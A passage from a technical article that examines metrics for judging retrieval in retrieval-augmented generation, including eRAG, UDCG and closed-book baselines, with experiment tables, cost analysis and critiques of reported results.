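The labels can differ for several reasons. The document at rank 2 may state the answer in a form that this reader can't use, like the *Balamory* table whose columns had run together. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues' study of LLM-specific utility found that, among passages people had marked as correct evidence, those that didn't help a given model tended to have higher perplexity for it, meaning their text was harder for the model to predict. The document at rank 3 may contain the answer even though no assessor looked at it. Or the reader may have been able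 to answer without the document, which eRAG doesn't check.

Some tasks have no simple right or wrong answer. If answers are scored by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, the labels are fractions, and Salemi and Zamani define precision as the average label and hit ratio as the highest. Labels of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 would give a precision of 0.4 and a hit ratio of 0.7. They report only these two metrics for such tasks because, they write, the others don't support fractional labels. Reciprocal rank does need yes-or-no labels, but the formula for NDCG doesn't require whole numbers.

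An eRAG label depends on the query, the document and the reader, but not on the other documents in the list. *Beyond Relevance* calls this context-independent utility and notes that most methods assume it because it keeps labelling manageable. Like the one-passage utility formula, eRAG therefore judges documents poorly when they are useful only together.

### The experiment behind it

Salemi and Zamani tested eRAG on five datasets from the *KILT* benchmark (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), in which every task draws on the same 2019 snapshot of Wikipedia. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one page. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true, and in Wizard of Wikipedia it is to write the next reply in a conversation.

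BM25 and Contriever, a retriever that matches by meaning, each supplied 50 passages per query. The reader was T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters that Salemi and Zamani had trained on lists of 50 BM25 passages. It used Fusion-in-Decoder, in which the model's encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question. The decoder then draws on all the results at once while it writes the answer.

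For each query, they computed a retrieval metric on the list and scored the answer the reader gave with all 50 passages. They then measured the correlation between the two across queries, separately for each retriever. Besides eRAG labels, they tried labels from answer-string matching, relevance judgments by the language model Mistral-7B, and KILT's provenance labels, which record where in Wikipedia the evidence for an answer is.

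The table gives Kendall's tau for the BM25 lists. The metric is NDCG, except for Wizard of Wikipedia, where it is precision.

| Label source | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRAG | 0.505 | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.404 | 0.504 |
| Contains the answer | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.370 | – | – |
| KILT provenance | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
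| Mistral-7B | 0.049 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.018 | −0.005 |

The Contriever lists produced similar numbers, and eRAG also led on every dataset with them. With each label source's best metric, eRAG's smallest lead is 0.168, on Natural Questions with BM25. There, eRAG with precision reached 0.529, and the answer-string labels with reciprocal rank reached 0.361.

With a tau of 0.5 and no ties, the metric and the answer score still put one in four pairs of queries in opposite orders. Some of the agreement follows from the design, since the eRAG labels and the final answers come from the same reader, and the same measure scores both against the same reference answers. The other three label sources don't have that advantage.

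The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of labels. On FEVER with BM25, the same eRAG labels gave a tau of 0.592 with reciprocal rank but only 0.301 with hit ratio. FEVER claims have only two possible verdicts, so the reader can pick the right one even when the passage is useless. Over 50 passages, the hit ratio is therefore probably 1 for nearly every claim, which leaves too little variation for a strong correlation.

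### Longer lists, larger readers and passages in the prompt

Salemi and Zamani varied the number of retrieved passages on Natural Questions, FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia. eRAG's correlations stayed higher than those of the other label sources, but all of them declined as the lists grew. Salemi and Zamani attribute the decline to the metrics, which add up separate labels while the reader uses the passages together. If so, single-document scoring is most reliable for short lists, where it is also least needed because having the reader process five passages together takes little computation.

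They also replaced T5-small with T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. The correlation was higher with the larger reader on some datasets and lower on others, but none of the differences were significant. T5-base is less than four times the size of T5-small and less than a thirtieth the size of an 8-billion-parameter reader.

In the last variation, the reader received its passages in a single prompt, as in most current systems. T5's input limit restricted this test to ten passages. On all three datasets, eRAG's scores correlated better with the performance of Fusion-in-Decoder than with that of the single-prompt reader, though not significantly so. Salemi and Zamani think this is partly because the Fusion-in-Decoder encoder, like eRAG, processes each passage by itself. The main results come from Fusion-in-Decoder, the kind of reader that suits eRAG best.

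Evidence from newer readers is mixed. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.1% of questions correctly with all 20 retrieved passages, and 76.2% when Zhang and colleagues gave it only those with positive utility. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 64.1% to 78.4%. No working system could match these numbers, because the selection uses the reference answers, but they show that a passage's effect on its own is highly informative about its effect alongside other passages. Trappolini and colleagues later found that eRAG correlated much more weakly with answer accuracy than the classical metrics did. They used six readers with 3 to 70 billion parameters and a word-overlap score for the labels.

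### Why the human labels did so badly

The provenance labels had a tau of 0.179 on Natural Questions and close to zero on three other datasets. These low values are weaker evidence against human relevance judgments than they appear, because the labels in the experiment were much coarser than the ones the annotators had made. Salemi and Zamani counted every 100-word passage of a page as relevant if KILT listed that page. A 3,000-word article with the answer in one paragraph would yield about 30 passages labeled relevant, nearly all of them useless for the question. A metric built on these labels measures whether the retriever found the right article.

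KILT also has labels finer than whole pages. Petroni and colleagues define provenance as spans of text, which can be as short as a single name or as long as a whole article. The spans are the short answer and the paragraph around it for Natural Questions, the answer itself for TriviaQA, supporting sentences for HotpotQA and FEVER, and the sentence the speaker relied on for Wizard of Wikipedia. Salemi and Zamani could have marked only the passages that overlap these spans, but they didn't report such a test. They may have chosen page-level labels because KILT's own retrieval scores are also page-level.

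The answer-string labels partly substitute for the missing test, since they also apply to single passages. Their tau was twice that of the provenance labels on Natural Questions, and 0.370 against 0.021 on HotpotQA. The coarse provenance labels therefore probably account for much of the poor result.

Provenance is also incomplete. Each Natural Questions item originally listed one Wikipedia page, although other pages could contain the answer. Petroni and colleagues hired crowd workers to look for more evidence, which raised the average to 1.57 pages per question. The workers often disagreed about whether a passage had enough evidence (kappa 0.3). The eRAG experiment gave passages from unlisted pages a label of 0 even if they stated the answer.

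The Mistral-7B result is similarly limited because it comes from one small model, released in 2023, that gave a yes or no for each passage. On several datasets, its labels had no measurable relation to answer quality. Trappolini and colleagues later found high agreement between two stronger judges whose prompts included the accepted answers, so Mistral-7B's failure is weak evidence about current judges.

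Later accounts sometimes dropped these qualifications. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that eRAG correlates with answer quality better than human annotations do, and concludes that evaluating each document's support for the output is "the most effective way to measure retrieval quality in RAG systems". The experiment supports only the claim that, for two small T5 readers, eRAG labels predicted answer quality better than page-level labels, an answer-string search and one weak judge.

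### Documents the retriever missed

eRAG gives a label only to documents that the retriever returned. If another passage in the collection would have led the reader to the right answer, it has no label and affects no score. When every label in a list is 0, the developer can't tell whether the retriever missed a useful passage or whether the collection doesn't have one.

This problem affects recall most. With eRAG labels, the only known useful documents are those in the list, so recall is 1 if the list has at least one useful document, and Salemi and Zamani evidently counted it as 0 otherwise. Recall is then the same as the hit ratio, and their results for the two metrics are identical on every dataset for which they report both.

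The recall and hit ratio rows are also identical for the provenance labels. KILT lists the relevant pages whether or not the retriever found them, so Salemi and Zamani could have computed true recall from these labels. The matching rows imply that they counted only the relevant passages the retriever found. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how well ordinary recall predicts answer quality.

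Average precision and NDCG have the same weakness, because both compare the list with a best possible list. Suppose retriever A returns five passages and only the first is useful to the reader. Retriever B returns the same first passage and two more useful ones at ranks 2 and 4. The table shows the scores when each retriever's labels come from its own list, and when the developer combines the labels from both lists.

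| Retriever and labels | Precision | Recall | Average precision | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, own list | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, own list | 0.6 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.967 |
| A, both lists | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.469 |
| B, both lists | 0.6 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.967 |

With separate labels, A scores perfectly and B scores slightly lower, although B found everything that A found and more. Combining the labels reverses the order. Precision puts B first with either set of labels because it divides by the length of the list, so it is the safest of these metrics for comparing retrievers with eRAG labels. The original experiment couldn't reveal the problem because it compared queries within one retriever's results instead of ranking retrievers.

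Combining labels from several retrievers is a form of the pooling that TREC organisers use, and it requires one short read per passage in the pool. Zhang and colleagues looked for useful passages among a retriever's top 20, then repeated the search after adding passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Selecting from the wider pool raised accuracy by a further 3.8 to 4.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, depending on the reader. The gain was 4.5 to 5.7 points on factual questions from MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches, and only 1.0 to 1.4 points on TriviaQA. An eRAG score from the top 20 alone would have missed these gains.

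### What eRAG saves

Salemi and Zamani base their claim that eRAG saves computation on the quadratic running time of a transformer. For $k$ documents of $w$ tokens each and an answer of $g$ tokens, they compare

$$\underbrace{g\,k^2 w^2}_{\text{one long read}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \underbrace{g\,k\,w^2}_{k \text{ short reads}}$$

The short reads should therefore take $k$ times less work, or 50 times less for 50 passages. The measured speed-up ranged from 1.2 to 3.3 times and averaged 2.5.

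One reason for the gap is that the formula doesn't fit the reader, Fusion-in-Decoder. *FiDO* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) counted this reader's operations. The encoder handles each passage separately, so its work grows in proportion to the number of passages, and the decoder adds only about a sixth as much. For 50 passages, the encoder does the same work in either kind of evaluation, but the decoder does more in eRAG because it has to write 50 answers instead of one.

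The measured speed-up probably comes from single-passage reads being easier to pack into large batches. The decoder has to keep data about every token of every passage in memory, and de Jong and colleagues could fit only 24 queries with 40 passages each on one chip at a time. The smallest speed-up, 1.2 times, was on Wizard of Wikipedia, where each of the 50 outputs is a full conversational reply.

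The memory saving is larger. On Natural Questions, end-to-end evaluation used 75 gigabytes and eRAG used 1.5 when it processed one passage at a time, which is the basis for the claim of "up to 50 times" less memory. When eRAG processed all 50 of a query's passages in parallel, it used between 4.1 and 6.5 gigabytes on the five datasets, or 7 to 16 times less than end-to-end evaluation. For the timing test, however, Salemi and Zamani ran both methods with the largest batches the GPU could hold, so a developer shouldn't expect the 50-fold memory saving and the 2.5-fold speed-up in the same run. The memory saving is still useful to someone with a small GPU.

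For readers that take all the passages in one prompt, the formula has a different flaw. It multiplies everything by the answer length $g$, as if the model reprocessed the whole prompt for every token it writes. *FuseRAG* (2026) describes how current systems process the prompt once and cache intermediate results, known as keys and values. The model then does new calculations only for the latest token and reuses the cached results for the rest.

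Even in the single pass over the prompt, the work grows much more slowly than the square of the prompt's length at ordinary lengths. A rough estimate can be adapted from De Jong and colleagues' count. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, each layer needs about $12nm^2$ multiplications for steps that process each token separately and $2n^2m$ for attention, which relates the tokens to each other. Here $m$ is the model's width, the length of the vector that represents each token. Only attention grows with the square of $n$, and the ratio of attention to the other work is $n/(6m)$. With a width of 4,096, typical of an 8-billion-parameter model, attention adds about 31% to the other work when the model reads 50 passages of 150 tokens together, and less than 1% when it reads them separately. Reading the 50 passages separately therefore saves a little under a quarter of the work of processing the prompt.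 For five passages, the saving is between 2% and 3%. This agrees with *PCR* (2026), a paper about faster RAG systems, which treats the time to process a prompt as proportional to its length.

Reading each passage separately also produces more text. A reader that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would write 50,000 tokens to label a 50-passage list, but only 1,000 for one end-to-end test. For such a reader, eRAG on a single list could easily take longer than the evaluation it is supposed to replace.

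An advantage of this method is that its labels can be reused. After running the reader once on each of 25 candidate passages, a developer can score any selection of five, in any order, without running it again. Replacing one passage in a list takes at most one more run on a single passage, rather than a new run on the whole list.

Caching doesn't remove this difference. A system can reuse stored results from an earlier prompt only for the identical text at the start of both prompts, because the results for each document also depend on the text before it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the same rule for the company's commercial service. *CacheWeaver* (2026) gives the example of two prompts that share 80% of their documents but start with different ones, so the second can reuse nothing from the first. According to *CacheClip* (2025), only the first retrieved passage benefits from caching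 in most cases.

Storing each document's results separately and joining them into a long prompt would avoid the problem if the reader's answers stayed the same, but they often change. *SAFE-KV* (2026) tested prompts assembled from document results cached in other contexts. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as it did after a normal full read on only 47.2% of 500 HotpotQA questions and 37.8% of questions from another multi-step dataset. A repair procedure raised the match to 98% or more, but it reprocessed most of the prompt, so it saved nothing over a full read when the system handled one request at a time.

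## Counting the harm done by misleading passages

An eRAG label is 0 both when the reader declines to answer from a passage and when the passage leads it to a confident wrong answer. A wrong answer can do more harm, because the user may act on it instead of looking elsewhere. Trappolini and colleagues designed UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), a metric that separates these cases by giving misleading passages scores below zero.

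Accuracy alone can hide this difference. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial RAG products, partly on questions about gaps in their knowledge, which they should have declined to answer. The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they wrongly answered between 16.7% and 98.1% of the gap questions. Ordinary accuracy ranked the products in the opposite order, with the one that was worst at abstaining first. These differences came from each product's policy on when to answer, not from its retriever. Retrieval metrics that never go below zero have a similar weakness, because they can't score a harmful passage lower than a harmless irrelevant one.

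### A signed score for each passage

To score a passage, the developer gives the reader the question and that passage alone, with the same instruction to abstain that the distracting effect relies on. The passage's utility is

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\big(1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)\big)$$

where $R(q,p)$ is +1 if the passage is relevant and −1 if it isn't. The second factor is the probability that the reader attempts an answer. For an irrelevant passage, this is the distracting effect, so the utility is the distracting effect with a minus sign. For a relevant passage, Trappolini and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the reader finds the answer in the passage.

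For the question about "On the Road Again", Amiraz and colleagues measured the utility of the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* as −1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only −0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. The passage about Willie Nelson's other songs has a utility of −0.34 for Falcon-3-3B, even though that model answered correctly when given this passage next to the relevant one.

UDCG still needs relevance labels to determine the sign. Trappolini and colleagues got these labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for four of their five datasets, showing it the question and the accepted answers, and the fifth dataset already had labels. They suggest that using a model judge takes about as much computation as measuring the abstention probability. That seems optimistic, because their judge writes a short justification with each verdict, while measuring the abstention probability requires no generated text.

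The abstention probability takes little computation. The reader processes one short prompt per passage, and the developer needs only the reader's probabilities for the first token of the reply. eRAG, by contrast, has the reader write a full answer for every passage. If a model reasons before it answers, its first token doesn't reveal whether it will abstain, so this method works only for readers that answer immediately.

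The developer also needs access to those probabilities, which rules out commercial services that return only text. A possible workaround is to run the reader several times on each passage and count how often it abstains. A few runs might be enough for most passages, since Amiraz and colleagues found that the distracting effect is usually very low or very high. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 72% of the values were below 0.2 or above 0.8.

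UDCG never checks whether the reader's answer is right. It assumes that a reader given a single relevant passage either answers correctly or abstains, and Trappolini and colleagues write that they never saw a wrong answer in this situation in preliminary experiments. Other evidence casts some doubt on this. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven readers only the correct passage, and the readers got between 78.5% and 84.1% of the questions right. Some of the failures were probably abstentions, or correct answers worded differently from the reference. But the small Qwen model in Hua and colleagues' *Balamory* example answered wrongly from a table that contained the answer. If it did the same under UDCG's prompt, UDCG would give the table a high positive utility because the model didn't abstain, while eRAG would correctly give it a 0.

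Labelling errors also distort UDCG more than they distort a classical metric. If the judge wrongly marks a useful passage as irrelevant, the passage counts as 0 instead of 1 in precision. In UDCG, its utility can change from +0.9 to −0.9, so the passage that helps the reader most gets the largest penalty.

### From passages to a list

The next step is to combine the utilities of the $k$ passages in a list. Let $u_i^+$ be the utility of passage $i$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i^-$ be its utility if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The learned version of the metric is

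$$UDCG_\theta = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\alpha_i u_i^+ + \beta_i u_i^-\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each position has two weights, $\alpha_i$ for help and $\beta_i$ for harm, so a five-passage list needs ten. The weights let the metric reflect where in the prompt a particular reader attends most. Trappolini and colleagues fitted them on 1,200 question-and-list examples from Natural Questions with a ranking support vector machine, a method for finding weights that put better lists above worse ones. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A developer who changes $k$ has to fit the weights again.

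The simpler version needs no training and ignores position:

$$UDCG = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(u_i^+ + \gamma\,u_i^-\big)\Big)$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much harm counts relative to help. Trappolini and colleagues use 1/3, which they report works well across models and datasets. If every relevant passage had a utility of exactly 1 and $\gamma$ were 0, the expression inside the sigmoid would be precision. UDCG therefore modifies precision by giving relevant passages fractional credit and subtracting a penalty for misleading ones.

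Suppose a list has one relevant passage with a utility of +0.9 and four weak distractors at −0.1 each. The mean positive utility is 0.9/5 = 0.18, and the mean negative utility is −0.4/5 = −0.08. Adding a third of the negative mean to the positive mean gives 0.18 − 0.08/3 = 0.153, and the sigmoid of this is the score, 0.538. If the distractors are hard, at −0.9 each, the mean negative utility is −0.72, the total is 0.18 − 0.72/3 = −0.06, and the score falls to 0.485. The table also includes two lists without a relevant passage.

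| Five-passage list | Precision | Mean positive utility | Mean negative utility | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant (+0.9), four weak distractors (−0.1) | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.538 |
| One relevant (+0.9), four hard distractors (−0.9) | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.72 | 0.485 |
| Five weak distractors (−0.1) | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.492 |
| Five hard distractors (−0.9) | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0.426 |

Precision gives the first two lists the same score, and UDCG puts them in the right order. But UDCG wrongly puts the second list slightly below the third. All six of Trappolini and colleagues' readers answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly from lists like the second, whereas the best a reader can do with the third list's five weak distractors is abstain. With $\gamma$ at 1/3, three distractors cancel out a relevant passage of the same strength, and the second list has four. Any $\gamma$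 below 0.29 would fix the order in this example.

UDCG scores also cover a narrow range, from 0.417 to 0.731, because the total inside the sigmoid lies between −1/3 and 1. A list whose passages all have a utility of 0 scores 0.5, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean that the retriever is about half as good as it could be. The scores are useful for ranking lists, and a difference of 0.05 between two lists is large. The sigmoid never changes the ranking, and the training-free version doesn't need it to limit the range because the means already do that. It matters more in the learned version, where the weights can be any size.

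UDCG scores can't be compared between lists of different lengths. A list with one relevant passage of utility 0.9 scores 0.711, but adding four passages of utility 0 lowers the score to 0.545. Those four passages would probably change the reader's answers little, since even weak distractors do little harm. UDCG is therefore a poor guide to how many passages to give the reader.

### Choosing the best five passages

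Trappolini and colleagues first tested the passage scores without the formula for lists. They took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about people, places and other entities), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and the English part of NoMIRACL, which includes relevance labels. For each question they scored the retriever's top 25 passages and let an oracle pick the best five. One oracle used yes-or-no relevance labels and another used the signed utilities. Both put every relevant passage ahead of every irrelevant one, so they differed mainly in which irrelevant passages filled the remaining places. The oracle with labels chose those the retriever had scored highest, and the oracle with utilities chose the least misleading.

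The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind, averaged over the five datasets.

| Reader | Correct, labels | Correct, utility | Abstained, labels | Abstained, utility | Wrong, labels | Wrong, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 71.6 | 72.9 | 13.4 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 8B | 73.5 | 75.1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 70B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
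| Gemma 4B | 74.2 | 76.0 | 7.6 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 18.5 | 21.8 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

The share of correct answers rose by only 0.7 to 1.8 points. Wrong answers fell much more, by 40% (Gemma 4B) to 68% (Llama 70B), and most of them became abstentions. For 13% of the questions, the retriever's top 25 had no relevant passage, and on these the reader was more likely to abstain when nothing in the prompt resembled an answer.

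How much this improvement is worth depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The gain is under two points if a wrong answer counts the same as an abstention, but 6.0 to 9.1 points, depending on the reader model, if each wrong answer cancels out a correct one. The second way of scoring suits an assistant for doctors better than it suits a trivia tool.

No working retriever could achieve these gains in the same way, because the labels come from the reference answers. The experiment also forced each oracle to fill five places, whereas anyone who knew which passages were relevant could leave out the rest. The result does show that irrelevant passages differ in how much harm they do, and that the probability that the reader abstains when given a single passage identifies the harmful ones well enough to change its answers when it is given a full list.

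A third oracle, which used eRAG labels, did worst, with 60.5% to 66.6% correct answers. It sometimes chose irrelevant passages over relevant ones, so only 71% to 77% of its lists contained a relevant passage. Trappolini and colleagues attribute its poor results to eRAG's failure to count harm and to their use of ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, for its labels. The use of ROUGE-L limits what the comparison can show about eRAG, because eRAG labels are meant to use the same measure as the final answers, which were judged here by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scoring rule also put eRAG at a disadvantage, because an irrelevant passage can get a high eRAG label when the reader answers from memory, but Trappolini and colleagues gave no credit for correct answers when the list had no relevant passage.

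### Agreement with the reader's answers

For the main test of UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues built ten lists of five passages for each question, sampled at random from the top 25, and had the six readers answer from each list. About half the lists contained a relevant passage. The researchers ranked the lists by outcome, with correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last, and measured the Spearman correlation between that order and the order given by each metric.

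The table gives averages over the six readers, calculated from the results that the paper reports for each reader and dataset.

| Dataset | eRAG | NDCG | Hit ratio | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.346 | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.548 | 0.606 |
| TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.712 |
| PopQA | −0.037 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.506 | 0.563 |
| BioASQ | 0.334 | 0.699 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.747 |
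| NoMIRACL | 0.001 | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.574 |
| All five | 0.178 | 0.543 | 0.555 | 0.578 | 0.640 |

UDCG has the highest average on every dataset. It leads precision by 0.112 on NoMIRACL but by only 0.026 on BioASQ. Among the readers, its lead over precision is largest with Qwen 7B (0.116) and smallest with Mistral 7B (0.027). The learned version averages 0.643 overall, almost the same as the simple one, although its weights came only from Natural Questions. The ten extra weights therefore add almost nothing, which fits the finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that position matters little in realistic lists.

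The paper reports that UDCG improves correlation by 36% over NDCG, "averaging across all considered LLMs and datasets", but its results support a smaller average gain. It also describes the improvement as 10 points, which is correct, since correlation rises from 0.543 to 0.643. A rise of that size is an increase of about 18%. Averaging the percentage gains of the simple version of UDCG over the 30 combinations of reader and dataset gives 22%, and the largest single gain is 92%, for Qwen 7B on NoMIRACL. The abstract of the version that Trappolini and colleagues published in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, still gives the improvement as "up to 36%".

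Plain precision, which uses the same yes-or-no labels as NDCG but ignores rank, achieves about a third of UDCG's improvement over NDCG, raising the average from 0.543 to 0.578. Dropping the rank discount may not explain all of this gain, because precision also separates lists that get the same NDCG despite having different numbers of relevant passages. Trappolini and colleagues compute the ideal ordering from the documents in the list itself, so a list of five whose only relevant passage is at rank 1 gets a perfect NDCG of 1, and so does a list of five relevant passages. Precision gives the first list 0.2 and the second 1.

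Reciprocal rank and the hit ratio help to separate these effects. Reciprocal rank depends on the position of the first relevant passage, while the hit ratio depends only on whether there is one. Their averages are 0.541 and 0.555, so ignoring rank adds 0.014 here. Going from the hit ratio to precision, which also reflects the number of relevant passages, adds another 0.022. By this estimate, counting relevant passages matters at least as much as ignoring their rank.

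The mix of test lists probably favors UDCG. About half of the lists had no relevant passage. All label-based metrics score such lists 0, so these metrics, unlike UDCG, can't predict which of the lists will mislead the reader and which will make it abstain. A good retriever's top five would probably include a relevant passage more often. The test set may also be small, because Trappolini and colleagues used 500 question-and-list pairs per dataset, which would be only 50 questions if each question contributed ten lists.

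### Which parts of the metric matter

To find out what each part of UDCG contributes, Trappolini and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured the correlations again on Natural Questions. The table shows averages over the six readers.

| Metric | Fractional credit for relevant passages | Penalty for misleading passages | Weights by position | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | No | No | No | 0.548 |
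| Learned, yes-or-no labels | No | No | Yes | 0.540 |
| UDCG with $\gamma = 0$ | Yes | No | No | 0.581 |
| Learned, positive utilities only | Yes | No | Yes | 0.576 |
| UDCG | Yes | Yes | No | 0.606 |
| Learned UDCG | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.606 |

The position weights did not improve the correlation in any of the three pairs. Fractional credit raised precision's correlation by 0.032, and the penalty for misleading passages added another 0.025. On this dataset, counting harm accounts for a little under 30% of UDCG's lead over NDCG, whose correlation averaged 0.518. Switching from NDCG to precision and adding fractional credit each contributed slightly more. The evidence supports including the penalty, but most of UDCG's advantage would remain without it.

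The penalty raised the correlation for every reader, though by very different amounts. For Qwen 7B it rose from 0.553 to 0.605, and for Llama 8B only from 0.599 to 0.611. Qwen 7B also lost the most accuracy when hard distractors replaced weak ones around a relevant passage. Even for Llama 70B, the largest reader, the correlation rose by 0.027.

Trappolini and colleagues also varied the length of the list from one to ten passages, using Qwen 7B on Natural Questions. UDCG had the highest correlation at every length, between 0.554 and 0.704, and its correlations varied less than those of the classical metrics. The standard deviation for NDCG was 1.6 times as large. They stopped at ten because they expected further passages to be mostly distractors, so the results may not hold for language models that receive 50 or 100 passages.

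### A second test by other researchers

*Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared UDCG with the classical metrics on the same five datasets and found a much smaller advantage for UDCG. The readers were Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4B, each given ten retrieved passages per question. Averaged over the 15 combinations of reader and dataset, the Spearman correlation was 0.380 for NDCG, 0.396 for UDCG and 0.409 for reciprocal rank. UDCG beat NDCG in ten of the 15 combinations but beat reciprocal rank in only five. With Mistral 7B, it scored below NDCG on every dataset except TriviaQA.

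Much of the disagreement may arise because Trappolini and colleagues compared lists for the same question, while Saleminezhad and colleagues compared scores across questions. Amiraz and colleagues had intended the distracting effect only for ranking passages within one question. A reader that already knows the answer may ignore the instruction to abstain, which gives every irrelevant passage a large distracting effect. UDCG would then score the list low even if the reader answers correctly. Comparing lists for the same question mostly hides this problem.

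Saleminezhad and colleagues also scored answers only as correct or incorrect, so an abstention presumably counted the same as a wrong answer, even though the penalty is meant partly to predict that difference. In the oracle experiment, using the signed scores mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions, and scoring only correctness would miss most of that improvement. UDCG is therefore easiest to justify when a developer compares retrievers on the same questions and treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer.

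Saleminezhad and colleagues have a more basic objection to UDCG, which also applies to eRAG. Scoring each passage alone ignores how the model reasons when it has the whole list, and it requires running the model separately for each passage. Their metrics instead use the reasoning the model writes when given the full list, for example by checking which passages it cites.

Neither study tested the cases where this objection should matter most. The datasets contain English questions with short, checkable answers, and Trappolini and colleagues list questions that need several steps, fact-checking and other languages as untested. On questions that need several steps, UDCG could count a helpful passage as harmful. The relevance judge in Trappolini and colleagues' study looks for passages that directly support an accepted answer, and its instructions warn against passages that give partial information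 and need outside knowledge to complete it. If the question is where *The Great Gatsby* is set, a passage explaining that West Egg is a village on Long Island doesn't mention the novel, so the judge would probably mark it irrelevant. If the reader answered "Long Island" from that passage alone, UDCG would count the correct answer as harm, even though the passage contains half of the evidence the reader needs.

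## Measuring how far documents shift the model's belief

A passage may get an eRAG label of 1 even when the reader could have answered the question without it. The usual test sets contain many questions that a reader can answer from memory. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passages. Their utility formula corrects for this by subtracting the closed-book score, which works for a whole list as well as for a single passage.

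### What the subtraction reveals

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with and without the 20 passages that one retriever returned for each question. The last two columns follow from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report separately for questions the model could and couldn't answer without passages.

| Dataset | Closed-book | With 20 passages | Wrong answers the passages corrected | Right answers the passages spoiled |
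|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.2% | 58.1% | 27.2% | 5.3% |
| TriviaQA | 75.5% | 88.3% | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| MS MARCO (factual) | 19.1% | 40.5% | 25.2% | 3.9% |

Accuracy with passages was highest on TriviaQA, but retrieval added only 12.8 points there, compared with 21.9 on Natural Questions. With passages, the reader model also got about one in seven of the Natural Questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

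Newer readers know more, so the baseline matters more. *RARE* (2026) reports that retrieval raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by between 7 and 33 points depending on the subject. The gain was smallest on general Wikipedia questions and largest where the model knew least. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) ran the same model closed-book and found that it could supply most of the correct answers to questions from KILT, the benchmark behind the eRAG experiment, but had no usable knowledge of the answers on two other benchmarks.

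Subtracting the closed-book result doesn't change which of two retrievers ranks higher, as long as the developer tests both with the same reader on the same questions and averages the scores, because both lose the same number of points. The subtraction helps the developer decide whether retrieval is worth having, compare its value across readers or datasets, and find the passages that changed an answer.

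Two variations on the subtraction can change the order. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) divides the difference by the closed-book score. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 then counts as 50% and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 as 12.5%, so questions the reader answers badly without documents get more weight. The ratio is undefined when the closed-book score is 0, which rules out exact match as the score. Tian and colleagues used a similarity score that averaged about 0.6 without documents.

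The other variation is to drop every question the reader can answer closed-book, which hides the answers a retriever spoils. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, retriever A corrects 27 of the reader's answers and spoils 5, while retriever B corrects 25 and spoils 1. B is better by two points overall, but A scores higher on the questions that remain after the filter. In one of its analyses, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) keeps only questions the model answers correctly alone, to study how passages override correct knowledge. That filter hides the answers a retriever corrects.

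### Adding knowledge and supplying evidence

A closed-book baseline measures added knowledge, so it undervalues passages that a system retrieves to give users evidence they can check.

The two aims are easy to confuse because the output can look the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that a citation may only attach a source to an answer the model already had, so accurate citations don't prove that the cited passage produced the answer. According to the survey, we can credit retrieval with a correct answer only if we show that the model couldn't answer without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

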